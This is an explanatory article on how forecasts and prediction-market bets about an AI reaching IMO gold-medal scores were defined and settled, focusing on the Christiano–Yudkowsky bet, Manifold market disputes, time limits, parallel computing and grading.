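# How bets and forecasts on AI olympiad gold were settled, and what was disputed

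## How does the olympiad work, and how is a bet on it settled?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. Seven countries sent teams to the first one, in Romania in 1959, and more than 110 now take part. Contestants write proofs for six difficult problems, and about one in twelve wins a gold medal. AI developers use the contest to measure machine reasoning. It suits this purpose because the problems are new each year and a lucky guess at an answer earns almost no points.

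From 2021 on, people also bet on whether a machine would reach a gold medal score. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, made one such bet, and traders on prediction markets bet on nearly the same event. In July 2025 the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold scores. Those reports did not fully settle the bets, because each bet had its own conditions about how long the system could run, who could translate the problems for it, who graded the proofs and whose confirmation counted.

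### Two mornings, six problems

Contestants sit the exam on two consecutive mornings, with four and a half hours each morning to solve three problems. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, they work alone and may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators, computers or phones. During the first half hour, they can send written questions to the Jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair.

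Each paper normally runs from easiest to hardest, so few people solve Problems 3 and 6. The blogger Simon Willison pointed out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that only six of the 630 contestants in 2025 got full marks on Problem 6.

Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum total for the six problems is 42. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, full marks require a complete and correct argument. A contestant who finds the right answer but can't prove it gets at most one point, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The host country appoints graders, called coordinators, who agree on each score with the contestant's team leader in a process the IMO calls coordination.

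### A gold threshold that moves

The Jury sets the cutoffs for gold, silver and bronze only after grading, when it ranks the contestants by total score. It aims for a ratio of one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, and can give medals to more than half the contestants only if two thirds of its members agree.

The target ratio of 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze leaves the Jury room for judgment. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026), Joseph Myers compared the Jury's past decisions with several formulas for approximating that ratio. Three of the formulas would have produced 46 golds in 2024, but the Jury gave 58. Since 2015, Jury members have voted using charts that show how many medals each option would produce. The charts leave out the scores to make it harder for team leaders to vote for the boundaries that suit their own team.

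The score needed for gold has changed a lot over the years relevant to these bets and forecasts. The thresholds below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Gold threshold | Gold medals | Contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 52 | 619 |
| 2022 | 34 | 44 | 589 |
| 2023 | 32 | 54 | 618 |
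| 2024 | 29 | 58 | 609 |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 | 630 |
| 2026 | 29 | 55 | 666 |

Four complete solutions make 28 points, which was comfortably enough for gold in 2021 but has not been enough since. In 2026 one British contestant took gold with 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on Problem 6. An AI system from the chip company NVIDIA also needed partial credit to reach gold that year. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved four problems completely and earned one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30.

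The 2025 gold threshold was 35 points, the score for five complete solutions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported exactly 35, so either would have missed gold with one point less.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. The medal cutoff depends on which problems are hard for teenagers, and different problems are hard for AI systems. If a year's problems are harder for the students but easier for AI systems, the cutoff falls while AI scores rise.

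An AI cannot win an IMO medal, because contestants must be school students under 20 on a national team. The Jury sets the threshold for gold using only the contestants' scores. When people say an AI won gold, they mean that its proofs earned, or would have earned, at least that year's threshold score.

### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

Human contestants write natural-language proofs, meaning ordinary prose with formulas. They skip steps that any competent reader could fill in, and the grader judges whether the remaining steps are valid.

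Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The author enters a theorem and its proof, and the Lean software checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. For example, a proof about two numbers, *a* and *b*, might say "by symmetry, we may assume that *a* is the smaller." A human grader accepts this after seeing that the two numbers play the same role in the problem. In Lean, the author has to prove that the other case reduces to this one, or the software rejects the proof. The software also gives no partial credit.

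Lean appeals to AI developers because a proof that passes its check is logically sound. Language models that write proofs in prose can produce steps that look right but are wrong, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explained. Humans had written very little Lean for a model to learn from, so Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its system that wrote proofs in Lean, on millions of machine-translated problems.

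A sound proof can be unpleasant to read. AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 in 2024, the hardest of that year, was valid, but it applied the same given property over and over in what Epoch AI described as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed in. The IMO publishes its problems in prose, so a person or a program must first translate each one into Lean, a step called formalization. If the translation is subtly easier than the original, a correct proof of it won't solve the original problem. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that works in both prose and Lean and uses a final judge to catch such errors. The judge compares the original problem and the prose solution with the Lean version, and rejects the result if they don't match.

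OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not use Lean in 2025. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that its model read the official problem statements and wrote natural-language proofs. This removed the need to translate the problems into Lean, but someone had to grade the proofs.

### Turning a forecast into a question with an answer

Before two people can settle a bet on the forecast "An AI will win IMO gold by 2025", they need resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the answer is yes. They usually also name a resolution source, such as a website or an organisation, as the authority on whether those conditions are met. Someone then has to read the source, apply the criteria and declare the result, which is called the resolution.

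Some bets are easy to settle. On the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* let traders bet on which of four ranges the gold threshold would fall into. Its one-line criterion was the cut-off on the official IMO website after the contest. At one point traders put 83% on the range from 28 to 34. The cut-off was 29, and there seems to have been nothing to dispute.

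A related Manifold question, *How many points above the gold cutoff will the best 2026 IMO AI get?*, was much more open to dispute. A perfect score in 2026 is 13 points above the cutoff (42 minus 29), but the question's creator counted only AIs that were finalized before the contest began and kept to 4.5 hours for each set of problems. No official scoreboard records whether an AI met these conditions. AlphaProof would have failed the first one in 2024, since Google DeepMind kept training it during the contest on variations of the contest problems, and the public knows this only because the company disclosed it.

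A small change in wording can change what a bet requires. After the 2025 threshold was known, Manifold traders still gave only a 22% chance that a *publicly available* language model would achieve IMO gold before 2026. Both companies had used models the public could not yet use.

The choice of source can also make a bet hard to settle. The IMO's results table lists human contestants. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, instead confirmed Google DeepMind's score in a statement that the company passed on and Dawn (2025) reported. Several markets had named other sources, including the IMO Grand Challenge (a 2019 proposal for an AI that wins gold in Lean) and the AIMO Prize (a fund for openly shared AI models).

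### When the answer is neither yes nor no

Some questions can't be settled as yes or no because the source may have shut down, the criteria may contradict each other, or the forecast may depend on a condition that was never met. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, on the condition that Google released AlphaProof's results. The gold that Google DeepMind reported that July came from a different system, a version of its language model Gemini Deep Think. If someone had made a bet based on the 70% forecast and no AlphaProof score had appeared, it would have made sense to call the bet off.

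Markets call this a void or N/A resolution. Suppose a trader spends $10 on 100 "yes" shares at 10 cents each, when the event seems unlikely. The shares pay $100 if the question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no. If the market voids the question and reverses all trades, as Manifold does with its play money, the trader gets the $10 back.

That is neutral for someone who had no idea what would happen, but it wipes out a $90 profit for someone who was about to win. The person on the other side, who paid $90 for 100 "no" shares and was about to lose all of it, gets everything back. A trader who sold early at a profit has to return the gain. So once most of the facts are known, people on the losing side have a strong reason to argue that the question was badly worded, and the winning side has a strong reason to deny it.

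Not every market can reverse its trades. Polymarket, which deals in cryptocurrency, has often used a 50–50 rule for questions without an answer, under which each "yes" or "no" share pays 50 cents. In the example above, the "yes" buyer would make $40 and the "no" buyer would lose $40.

### Who makes the call

The two people who make a private bet decide how to settle it. They can ask each other what they meant, bring in an arbiter, or agree to a draw, and one of them can concede even when the wording would let them avoid losing. But nothing forces them to agree. Often the stake is small and they care more about having been right in public, which can make some people more stubborn and others more gracious.

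Markets have less freedom to interpret a question because their shares belong to strangers, who may have bought them for a particular phrase in the criteria. A decision that follows the question's intent over its exact wording takes winnings away from anyone who traded on that wording, and nobody can ask several hundred people what they had in mind.

On Manifold, almost anyone can write a question, and by default the person who wrote it also resolves it, though the site's moderators can step in. That person may well hold shares in the outcome. Traders use mana, a currency without cash value. This setup makes questions very easy to create, so a popular topic like IMO gold attracts dozens of them, with slightly different wordings and different people resolving them.

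Kalshi and Polymarket deal in real money and settle bets more formally. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, publishes rules for each contract and determines the outcome itself. Polymarket has mostly relied on an outside system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. Anyone who disagrees can put up a deposit against it, and if the dispute persists, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. Those voters may know nothing about olympiad mathematics, so they have to rely mostly on the written criteria.

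Metaculus is a forecasting site where nobody trades. Forecasters enter a probability, the site's staff resolve the question, and each forecaster gets points based on the probability they gave to what happened. If the staff annul a question, it doesn't count toward anyone's score. If they resolve one wrongly, it annoys people who care about their track record, but nobody loses money.

### The scores at stake

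Google DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded its proofs under the IMO's rules. According to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers in 2025, while OpenAI, which had not formally entered, said three former medalists had verified its score.

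The first perfect scores came a year later. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) scored 42 points. According to an AFP story in The Standard, the company said it had submitted the answers to the IMO's organisers for grading, and Huawei also announced full marks. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. In tests for the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also completed all six problems, under unofficial grading.

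In the table, "official" means that the IMO's own graders scored the answers, and "self" means that the developer chose the graders.

| Reported | Developer | System | Score | Gold threshold | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Gowers and Myers |
| 19 July 2025 | OpenAI | Experimental reasoning model | 35 | 35 | Self |
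| 21 July 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Official |
| July 2026 | Xiaohongshu | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | Official, by the company's account |
| 22 July 2026 | Huawei | Celia | 42 | 29 | Not named |
| September 2026 | NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30 | 29 | Official |

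## What exactly did Christiano and Yudkowsky bet in 2021?

The bet came out of an argument about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expected fast but fairly continuous progress, with AI visibly speeding up the world economy for some years before any system could outthink humanity. Yudkowsky thought the decisive jump could come with little warning, while the economy still looked ordinary. Christiano had argued for his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky responded to it live in a group chat in September 2021, and his discussion with Christiano went up on the forum LessWrong that November. The two then made their olympiad forecasts in a comment thread. Christiano restated them in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and most of the later confusion about the terms goes back to that post.

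### Looking for something to disagree about

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find an event that would happen soon and to which they gave clearly different odds. Yudkowsky named several things that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't really expect those either. They also considered betting on very fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky might not have been able to collect until shortly before the end of the world, which Christiano found "kind of unsatisfying".

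Mathematics was a more promising subject for a bet. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving needed only one good idea to advance rapidly, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed by an AI winning IMO gold in 2024. Christiano said a win in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level". He agreed that the field could advance a long way once somebody spent serious money on it, but he didn't think it would get far enough to win gold by then.

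Another commenter mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave an AI about an 8% chance of meeting the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was absurdly low and replied that his own probability was at least 16%, which he got roughly by doubling their figure. He added that he would have to think more before saying how much higher he would go.

Christiano's probability changed more. He went from 1% to 2% for 2024, then gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. He then judged whether a very impressive theorem prover could have won gold at each of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020. Four looked unlikely, four looked tough but possible, and two (2011 and 2015) looked possible. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold, so he raised his probability of gold to 8%. He kept 4% for a harder event, an AI solving the hardest problem of a contest. He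 made this revision within a week and without any news about AI.

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a system that had solved some olympiad problems in formal mathematics, which prompted Christiano to write the forecasts down properly. He listed his own probability of an AI winning gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025 as 8%, and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. A silver or bronze medal would not count, because he thought those much more likely (maybe 20%, though he said he had hardly considered it). Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for that. Neither man staked any money.

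### The "hardest problem", and why gold is a noisy target

Christiano would have preferred to look at each exam and pick the hardest problem himself. He thought it safer to commit to a rule in advance, and the rule was this:

- Normally the hardest problem is Problem 6.
- If Problem 6 is geometry, use Problem 3 instead.
- If Problem 3 is combinatorics and Problem 6 is algebra, also use Problem 3.

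The exceptions reflect what Christiano expected machines to be good at. Software can turn most olympiad geometry problems into equations and solve them by calculation, even when a student would need a lot of insight. Some kinds of algebra can be solved in a similar way. Combinatorics problems often describe a one-off game or arrangement that no standard method fits, and he expected machines to take longest to solve these.

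In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which was the hardest one for the students. But Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule picks Problem 3, which AlphaProof didn't solve.

One commenter asked why anyone would bet on the hardest problem rather than on gold, since a total over six problems averages out the luck. Christiano answered that this works for humans but much less well for machines. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical. Problems 2 and 5 can sometimes be solved by brute force, as can most geometry problems. In some years four solutions are enough for gold, but which years those are has little to do with whether the problems suit a machine. An AI would also get four tries, from 2022 to 2025. His probability of gold was therefore mostly the probability that one of the four exams would happen to suit a computer, which wasn't quite what he had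 a strong opinion about.

A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputedly harder than the IMO, took this argument further using the 2015 IMO. Problems 3 and 4 were geometry that a program could solve mechanically. Problem 1 was easy combinatorics, Problem 2 was an equation in whole numbers, and Problem 5 was an equation whose unknown is a function. A collection of specialised solvers might have solved all five and scored 35 without being able to solve Problem 6, which was harder combinatorics. On this view, Christiano's two probabilities were much too close together, because an AI was far likelier to win gold than to solve the hardest problem.

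Someone else argued the reverse, that the problem meant to be hardest can be trivial for a machine, because the people who choose IMO problems don't consider how hard they are for software. For example, Problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that a standard routine might prove in one line. Christiano agreed, and guessed that there was perhaps a 10% chance of such an inequality being the hardest problem at least once in four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give a 5% chance, which is higher than the 4% he had given for an AI solving the hardest problem by any route. He kept the 4%, and said it would be fair to mark him down if an AI succeeded by solving such an inequality, though he would consider it a bit of a technicality.

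Four complete solutions were enough for gold in 2021, the last contest before the two men made their forecasts, but not in any of the four contests that the bet covered. Four solutions came closest in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and fell one point short of gold. In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market based on the bet, Christiano called the 2024 result a pretty good match for what he had thought possible. He estimated that solving problems of those kinds would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

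### Keeping score in bits

The two men staked reputation, which Christiano measured as epistemic credit. This measure compares how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, expressed in bits. One bit means that the winner gave the outcome twice as much probability as the loser did.

If an AI got gold, the relevant numbers were 16% and 8%:

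log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂(2) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky.

If no AI got gold, they were the probabilities of *no* gold, 84% for Yudkowsky and 92% for Christiano:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit to Christiano.

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely, so an AI's failure to win it would be weak evidence for either of them. Each still expected to come out slightly ahead by his own probabilities. Christiano thought he had a 92% chance of gaining 0.13 bits and an 8% chance of losing 1, for an average gain of about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky's average gain, using his own probabilities, was about 0.05 bits.

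Scoring in bits also requires exact probabilities, but Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if an AI won gold, so he asked him to name a higher figure in advance if he believed one. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if an AI won gold, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits instead of 0.13 if none did. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky about it and afterwards announced that he would treat the forecast as exactly 16%.

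Commenters disputed how much winning the bit should change the weight people give each man's views. Christiano had first written that people who used to give the two of them equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if gold came, and Christiano 1.1 times the weight if it didn't. One reader called this far too strong, given that neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. The reader suggested factors closer to 1.05 and 1.005, and wanted the change to depend on more than a yes or no result, so that a gold in 2022, for example, would count for more than one in 2025.

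Christiano replied that the factor of 2 is right if the two forecasters are literally competing for weight in a pool of experts, or betting their credibility on a market. But he gave reasons to update less. People already have other evidence about both men, which overlaps with this bet. The bet also compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, while people care about whose picture of AI is right. He agreed that the doubling was "unreasonable as a prescription" and moved it into a footnote, adding there that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, but he kept the bit itself in the main text.

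A single event that both sides gave less than a one-in-five chance is weak evidence of who understands AI better. Christiano had said in the original thread that he would like several such bets, but they found only one. If there had been eight, with Christiano giving each event a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%, Christiano would have doubled his relative weight by winning all eight. Losing one of the eight would have put Yudkowsky ahead by a factor of about 1.5.

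Christiano said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40% or so. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", the abrupt transition that Yudkowsky was worried about, from 30% to 50%. But he described the bet as mostly a test of one hunch about a field he had never worked in. It couldn't test whether progress is smooth in areas with heavy investment, because theorem proving had received little.

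### Before the contest, or by the end of the year?

The bet's weakness was its deadline. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest, so that everyone could be sure it hadn't seen the problems. When Yudkowsky noticed this, he edited his comment to call the rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast false even if the ability existed. He said he would stand by a probability above 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

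Yudkowsky's sentence went on to suggest measuring the capability on past IMO problems that the AI had not trained on, if such a set was available. Christiano replied that he didn't care about open-sourcing either, and that he wasn't very worried about whether they could judge overfitting (success that comes from having trained on the test problems). But when he quoted Yudkowsky in a February 2022 post, he stopped at "end of 2025" and left out the part about past problems. Just below the quotation, he summed up both forecasts as about an AI "made before the IMO". Yudkowsky commented on the post and didn't object.

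The Manifold market's description repeated the shortened quotation. Traders then argued at length over what Yudkowsky had meant, apparently without the omitted half-sentence that best answers the question.

Suppose a company finishes a model in November 2025 whose training data excludes the 2024 olympiad problems. The company gives the model those problems under contest time limits, and it solves five of the six. By Yudkowsky's wording, the capability exists before the end of 2025, so he wins. By Christiano's wording, the model was finished sixteen months too late to count for the 2024 contest, and it hasn't attempted the 2025 problems. The table applies the two wordings to this case and others.

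| What happens | Christiano: built before the IMO | Yudkowsky: capability by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model finished in June 2025 gets gold on the 2025 problems in July | Yes | Yes |
| The same model first tries the 2025 problems in October | Yes, if nobody has adjusted it since June | Yes |
| A model finished in November 2025 gets gold on 2025 problems it never saw | No | Yes |
| A model finished in November 2025 gets gold on older problems it never saw | No | Yes |
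| A model finished in November 2025 gets gold after training on the solutions | No | No |

Traders had a version of this argument in early 2025 about o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. On Manifold, a user called AdamK proposed testing it on the 2024 IMO. He thought a gold score should settle the bet, at least in spirit, if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman disagreed and bought 10,000 mana of "no". He thought the market should obviously resolve "no" if o3 got gold on the 2024 problems but no model built before the 2025 contest got gold on that one, because the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano then said that he would now judge only by the 2025 IMO, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

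Other traders worried more about cheating, deliberate or not. Olympiad solutions go online within about a day, often in several versions. One Manifold user pointed out that any model released in December 2025 would almost certainly have been trained on them. Its developer might say it had filtered them out, but that is hard to do reliably and harder for outsiders to check. The same user noted that "built before the IMO" is also unclear, because developers train models in stages. A company could release a model in October and say its data stopped in May, yet still have let the problems in at some stage. Christiano's version therefore reduces the contamination problem without eliminating it.

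Austin Chen, who created the market, told Manifold traders that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky had started from "before the IMO" and switched to "end of 2025" once he saw the open-source rule, while Christiano had never taken up the change. Chen kept the later deadline but would change it if Yudkowsky said otherwise. Yudkowsky didn't choose between the two deadlines on Manifold. When a trader there asked how likely he was to rule on edge cases, he replied that it had been "a fairly noticeable debate" and that he expected he and Christiano would work out how it had settled.

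Christiano explained the gap most fully in his 2025 comment on Manifold. He acknowledged that he too had once used the phrase "end of 2025", when he gave his figure of less than 4%, before he had looked at any problems or medal cutoffs. But to define something they could bet on, he said, he had used the Grand Challenge's definition and the higher figure of 8%, and Yudkowsky "never stepped in to correct it". He preferred his own version partly because it was more precise and didn't require anyone to make a judgment about overfitting.

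Christiano thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of 2025. Yudkowsky had said 16%, so a win under this looser deadline would earn him log₂(0.16 / 0.10), or about 0.68 bits, roughly a third less than the 1 bit he would earn under the stricter one. If Yudkowsky claimed victory that way, Christiano wrote, "I don't love it but it's not crazy"; it would just mean that they had been predicting different events.

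Christiano was less flexible about old exams. He said that letting an AI attempt any past IMO at any time was "obviously not what we had in mind", and that he would have given that version a much higher probability. This seems slightly inconsistent with the 2021 thread, where Yudkowsky had explicitly mentioned past problems. But Yudkowsky had asked for problems the AI had not trained on, which is a stricter test than letting a company pick any old exam.

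### The conditions of 2025

Christiano's comment mainly listed conditions for conceding or claiming victory. He published it no later than 4 June 2025, when Sempere (2025) reported in *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* that Christiano had spelled out how to resolve the question. That was about six weeks before 15 July, the date by which Christiano required the AI to exist.

He also explained that "built before the IMO" meant the software had been written, the computers physically existed, and someone had chosen the program and settings for the attempt. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report whichever one got gold, or give one system a hundred full-length attempts. It could split its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt, if an automatic rule picked the answer. If a hundred different companies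 each tried, one success would be enough.

If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, Christiano would assume it had played fair unless there were clear signs otherwise. He would be more suspicious of a longer delay, because a company whose system was finished before the contest would have no obvious reason to wait. The remaining conditions covered running time, translation into formal languages, and grading.

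## Did an AI that ran for days meet the time limit?

Christiano's 2025 conditions gave an AI 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, the same as a human contestant. The best result of the previous year did not meet that limit. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved one olympiad problem within minutes but had taken up to three days to solve the others.

### Three days for a morning's exam

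Three days is 72 hours. That is 16 times the length of one exam session, 8 times the nine hours a contestant gets for all six problems, and 48 times the hour and a half a contestant has per problem if they divide a session evenly.

AlphaGeometry 2, a program that handles only geometry, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated statement. The slower solutions came from AlphaProof, which kept training on variations of the contest problems until it had full solutions.

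Google DeepMind wrote that solutions took "up to" three days, so AlphaProof may have finished some of its three much sooner. But only the geometry solution certainly fit into an exam session, and it earned 7 of the 28 points.

The overrun did not affect bets on gold, because 28 points was one short of the gold threshold. Traders on the main gold market still thought the result made a later gold more likely. Someone posted the announcement there with the words "It's over", and Manifold showed a 30-percentage-point jump in the probability beside the post.

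### The market on silver

The overrun did matter to a smaller market, Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver (but not gold)*, which ran until the end of 2025 and had 226 traders. Its description contained only a link to the gold market, with no rules of its own. Google DeepMind had announced a "silver-medal standard", so the answer looked like yes based on the question's wording alone.

The market's creator ruled otherwise in a comment. In the creator's opinion, the result was disqualified because the system had taken roughly 15 times as long as the limit allowed. The creator also considered whether it mattered that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and didn't think that disqualified the result. Because this market was based on the gold market, which was based on the bet, the creator would probably defer to Christiano or Yudkowsky if either of them said what should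 count. The creator hadn't looked into the matter in depth and didn't promise to stick to the ruling.

One trader, who had just sold 937 mana of "yes", replied that all this belonged in the description, since the question as written now resolved yes. The creator thought a comment was enough, but admitted that a better market creator would have given an opinion sooner. Other traders wanted a stricter ruling because they thought the translation had done part of the AI's work.

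The ruling seems reasonable, because the gold market's description mentioned "time controls" and a student who needed three days would not have won a silver medal. But the complaint about the description is also fair. Traders could learn that there was a time limit only by following a link and then inferring that a condition on gold also applied to silver.

Most traders expected the delay to be short. One called the 94% price about reasonable, since developers had a year to improve their systems and could rent more computers. A trader called Bayesian saw a different danger for "yes", which was that the next systems would get gold and nobody would report the shame of only getting silver. AdamK answered that people would run publicly available reasoning models on the problems and post the scores, whether or not the developers did.

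Bayesian's worry was partly borne out in July 2025. One trader, who bought a little "no", went through the results:

- OpenAI and Google DeepMind had scored gold, which the creator had said would not count.
- Harmonic, an American company that builds AI for writing Lean proofs, had also reported gold. It had exceeded 4.5 hours on some problems, so the trader thought it failed the gold market's standard too.
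- ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a silver score but had apparently spent three days on the problems.
- Numina, a group that develops open mathematical AI, had solved nothing.

That left Huawei, with a reported 34 points, one below gold. Traders found Chinese news stories about the score and a public copy of the solutions, but nobody in their exchange mentioned how long Huawei's system had run, which was the fact they needed under the creator's ruling. The market was still open at the start of August 2025, and traders put the chance of yes at 75%.

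The creator treated an overrun as a reason to reject a whole result, but could have rejected only the late solutions. Nobody in the discussion seems to have raised this alternative. Suppose a system solves four problems in time and a fifth after two days. If the whole result is rejected, it has no valid score. If only the late solution is rejected, it still has 28 points, which was a silver score in 2025, so a late gold could have settled the market as yes.

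Other question writers handled time differently. The description of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required the AI to finish "under the same time limits as human competitors". Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?* settled as no for 2024 and yes for 2025. Its creator mainly required that developers write and train the AI before the contest. AlphaProof trained during the contest, so it would have failed that requirement however long it took.

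### Two hours counts, three hours doesn't

A limit of 4.5 hours per session is easy to apply if a company runs its AI for one session and stops. But a company may instead publish only how long its AI took on each problem it solved, as Google DeepMind more or less did in 2024.

Christiano wrote on Manifold that, unless the company said otherwise, he would assume the AI divided its time equally among the day's problems and stopped working on each one once it had solved it.

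In his example, an AI solves Problem 4 in almost no time, solves one of the other two problems that day, and fails to solve the last. If the second solution took two hours, it counts, because the AI would also have spent two hours on the unsolved problem, for a total of four. If the second solution took three hours, the total is six. The session would have ended after 2.25 hours on each of those two problems, with neither solved, so the AI gets no credit for either.

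The same assumption gives a general test. Call the times for the solved problems *a*, *b* and *c*, from shortest to longest.

| Solved that day | All the solutions count if |
|---|---|
| One problem | 3*a* ≤ 4.5 hours |
| Two problems | *a* + 2*b* ≤ 4.5 hours |
| Three problems | *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 4.5 hours |

An unsolved problem therefore reduces the time allowed for the others. An AI that solves two problems instantly may take the full 4.5 hours on the third. If it solves one instantly and never solves the second, it has 2.25 hours for the third.

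AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 in 2024 fits this pattern. AlphaGeometry 2 had solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds, and neither system solved Problem 5. Under Christiano's rule, AlphaProof would have had to solve Problem 6 in about two and a quarter hours to get credit for it.

The assumption of equal time can be unfair to a system that is good at recognising which problems it can solve. A strong student, for example, may abandon a hopeless problem after 20 minutes. Christiano therefore made an exception for any system with an explicit algorithm for allocating its time. A company could also avoid the assumption by reporting how long its system spent on the problems it failed to solve.

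He had a harsher rule for companies that didn't publish how long their systems took. He would first ask them, and if he got no answer and the system's design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume it had taken more than 4.5 hours "and that's why details aren't forthcoming". He doubted the equal-time rule would ever come up, but thought this one might.

### What does the clock measure?

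A student has one brain, so 4.5 hours on the clock is 4.5 hours of thinking, but a developer can run thousands of chips at once. In principle, 16 identical computers running for 4.5 hours do as much work as one running for 72 hours.

Some people therefore thought it petty to hold the three days against AlphaProof. If the search could run on more machines at once, the overrun mostly reflected how many machines Google DeepMind had used. The obvious reply is that the company hadn't used more, and a bet on a result shouldn't pay out for a faster run that never happened. Christiano's 2025 conditions similarly required the computers to exist physically before the contest, so an estimate of what a cluster 16 times larger could have done would not count.

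It is also uncertain how much of the work can run in parallel. ByteDance's system is a useful example because *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes its steps. In its heaviest setting, the system first generates about 5,000 conjectures, which are guesses at facts that might help with the problem. It tries to prove or disprove each one, keeps the proven ones as lemmas (smaller results it can use in a longer proof), and uses these to suggest more conjectures. After days of this, it has several thousand lemmas and selects a few hundred for an attempt at the main problem.

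With 16 times as many machines, the whole process would probably still take much more than a sixteenth of the time, because some steps have to wait for others. More machines would help with the first 5,000 conjectures, since the system can try them all at once. But it can't try a conjecture before it has proved the lemma that suggested it, and it can't start the final attempt until it has the selected lemmas. Even the lightest setting takes an hour or two, and the final attempt uses the medium setting, which can take hours to days.

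Google DeepMind's 2025 system also worked in parallel, but it finished within the 4.5-hour limit. The company's announcement described "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before giving a final answer. This raises the opposite worry, that an AI can meet the time limit and still do far more thinking than a student could. Terence Tao compared it to giving students a machine in which months or years pass during the exam.

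The case for allowing parallel computing is that a brain also does many things at once, and nobody counts that against a student. Any cap on computing would also be arbitrary, because there is no agreed way to convert a student's thinking into chip-hours. And someone who uses an AI for real work mostly cares how soon the answer arrives and what it costs, not how many processes ran.

This argument works for a bet about whether an AI can do something within a given time, but less well for comparing an AI with a student, or two AIs with each other. If one company uses a thousand times as much computing as another to get the same score, their systems differ greatly even if both finish on time. Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting on whether a machine would get gold at all, and neither had set a computing budget.

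Christiano's conditions allowed an AI to try a hundred approaches in parallel within one attempt, if each used at most 1% of the company's computing power, but did not allow it to make a hundred full-length attempts.

The numbers show why. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of gold on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

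If a system misses gold 19 times out of 20, a company that ran it 100 times and published only the best attempt would almost certainly still report gold.

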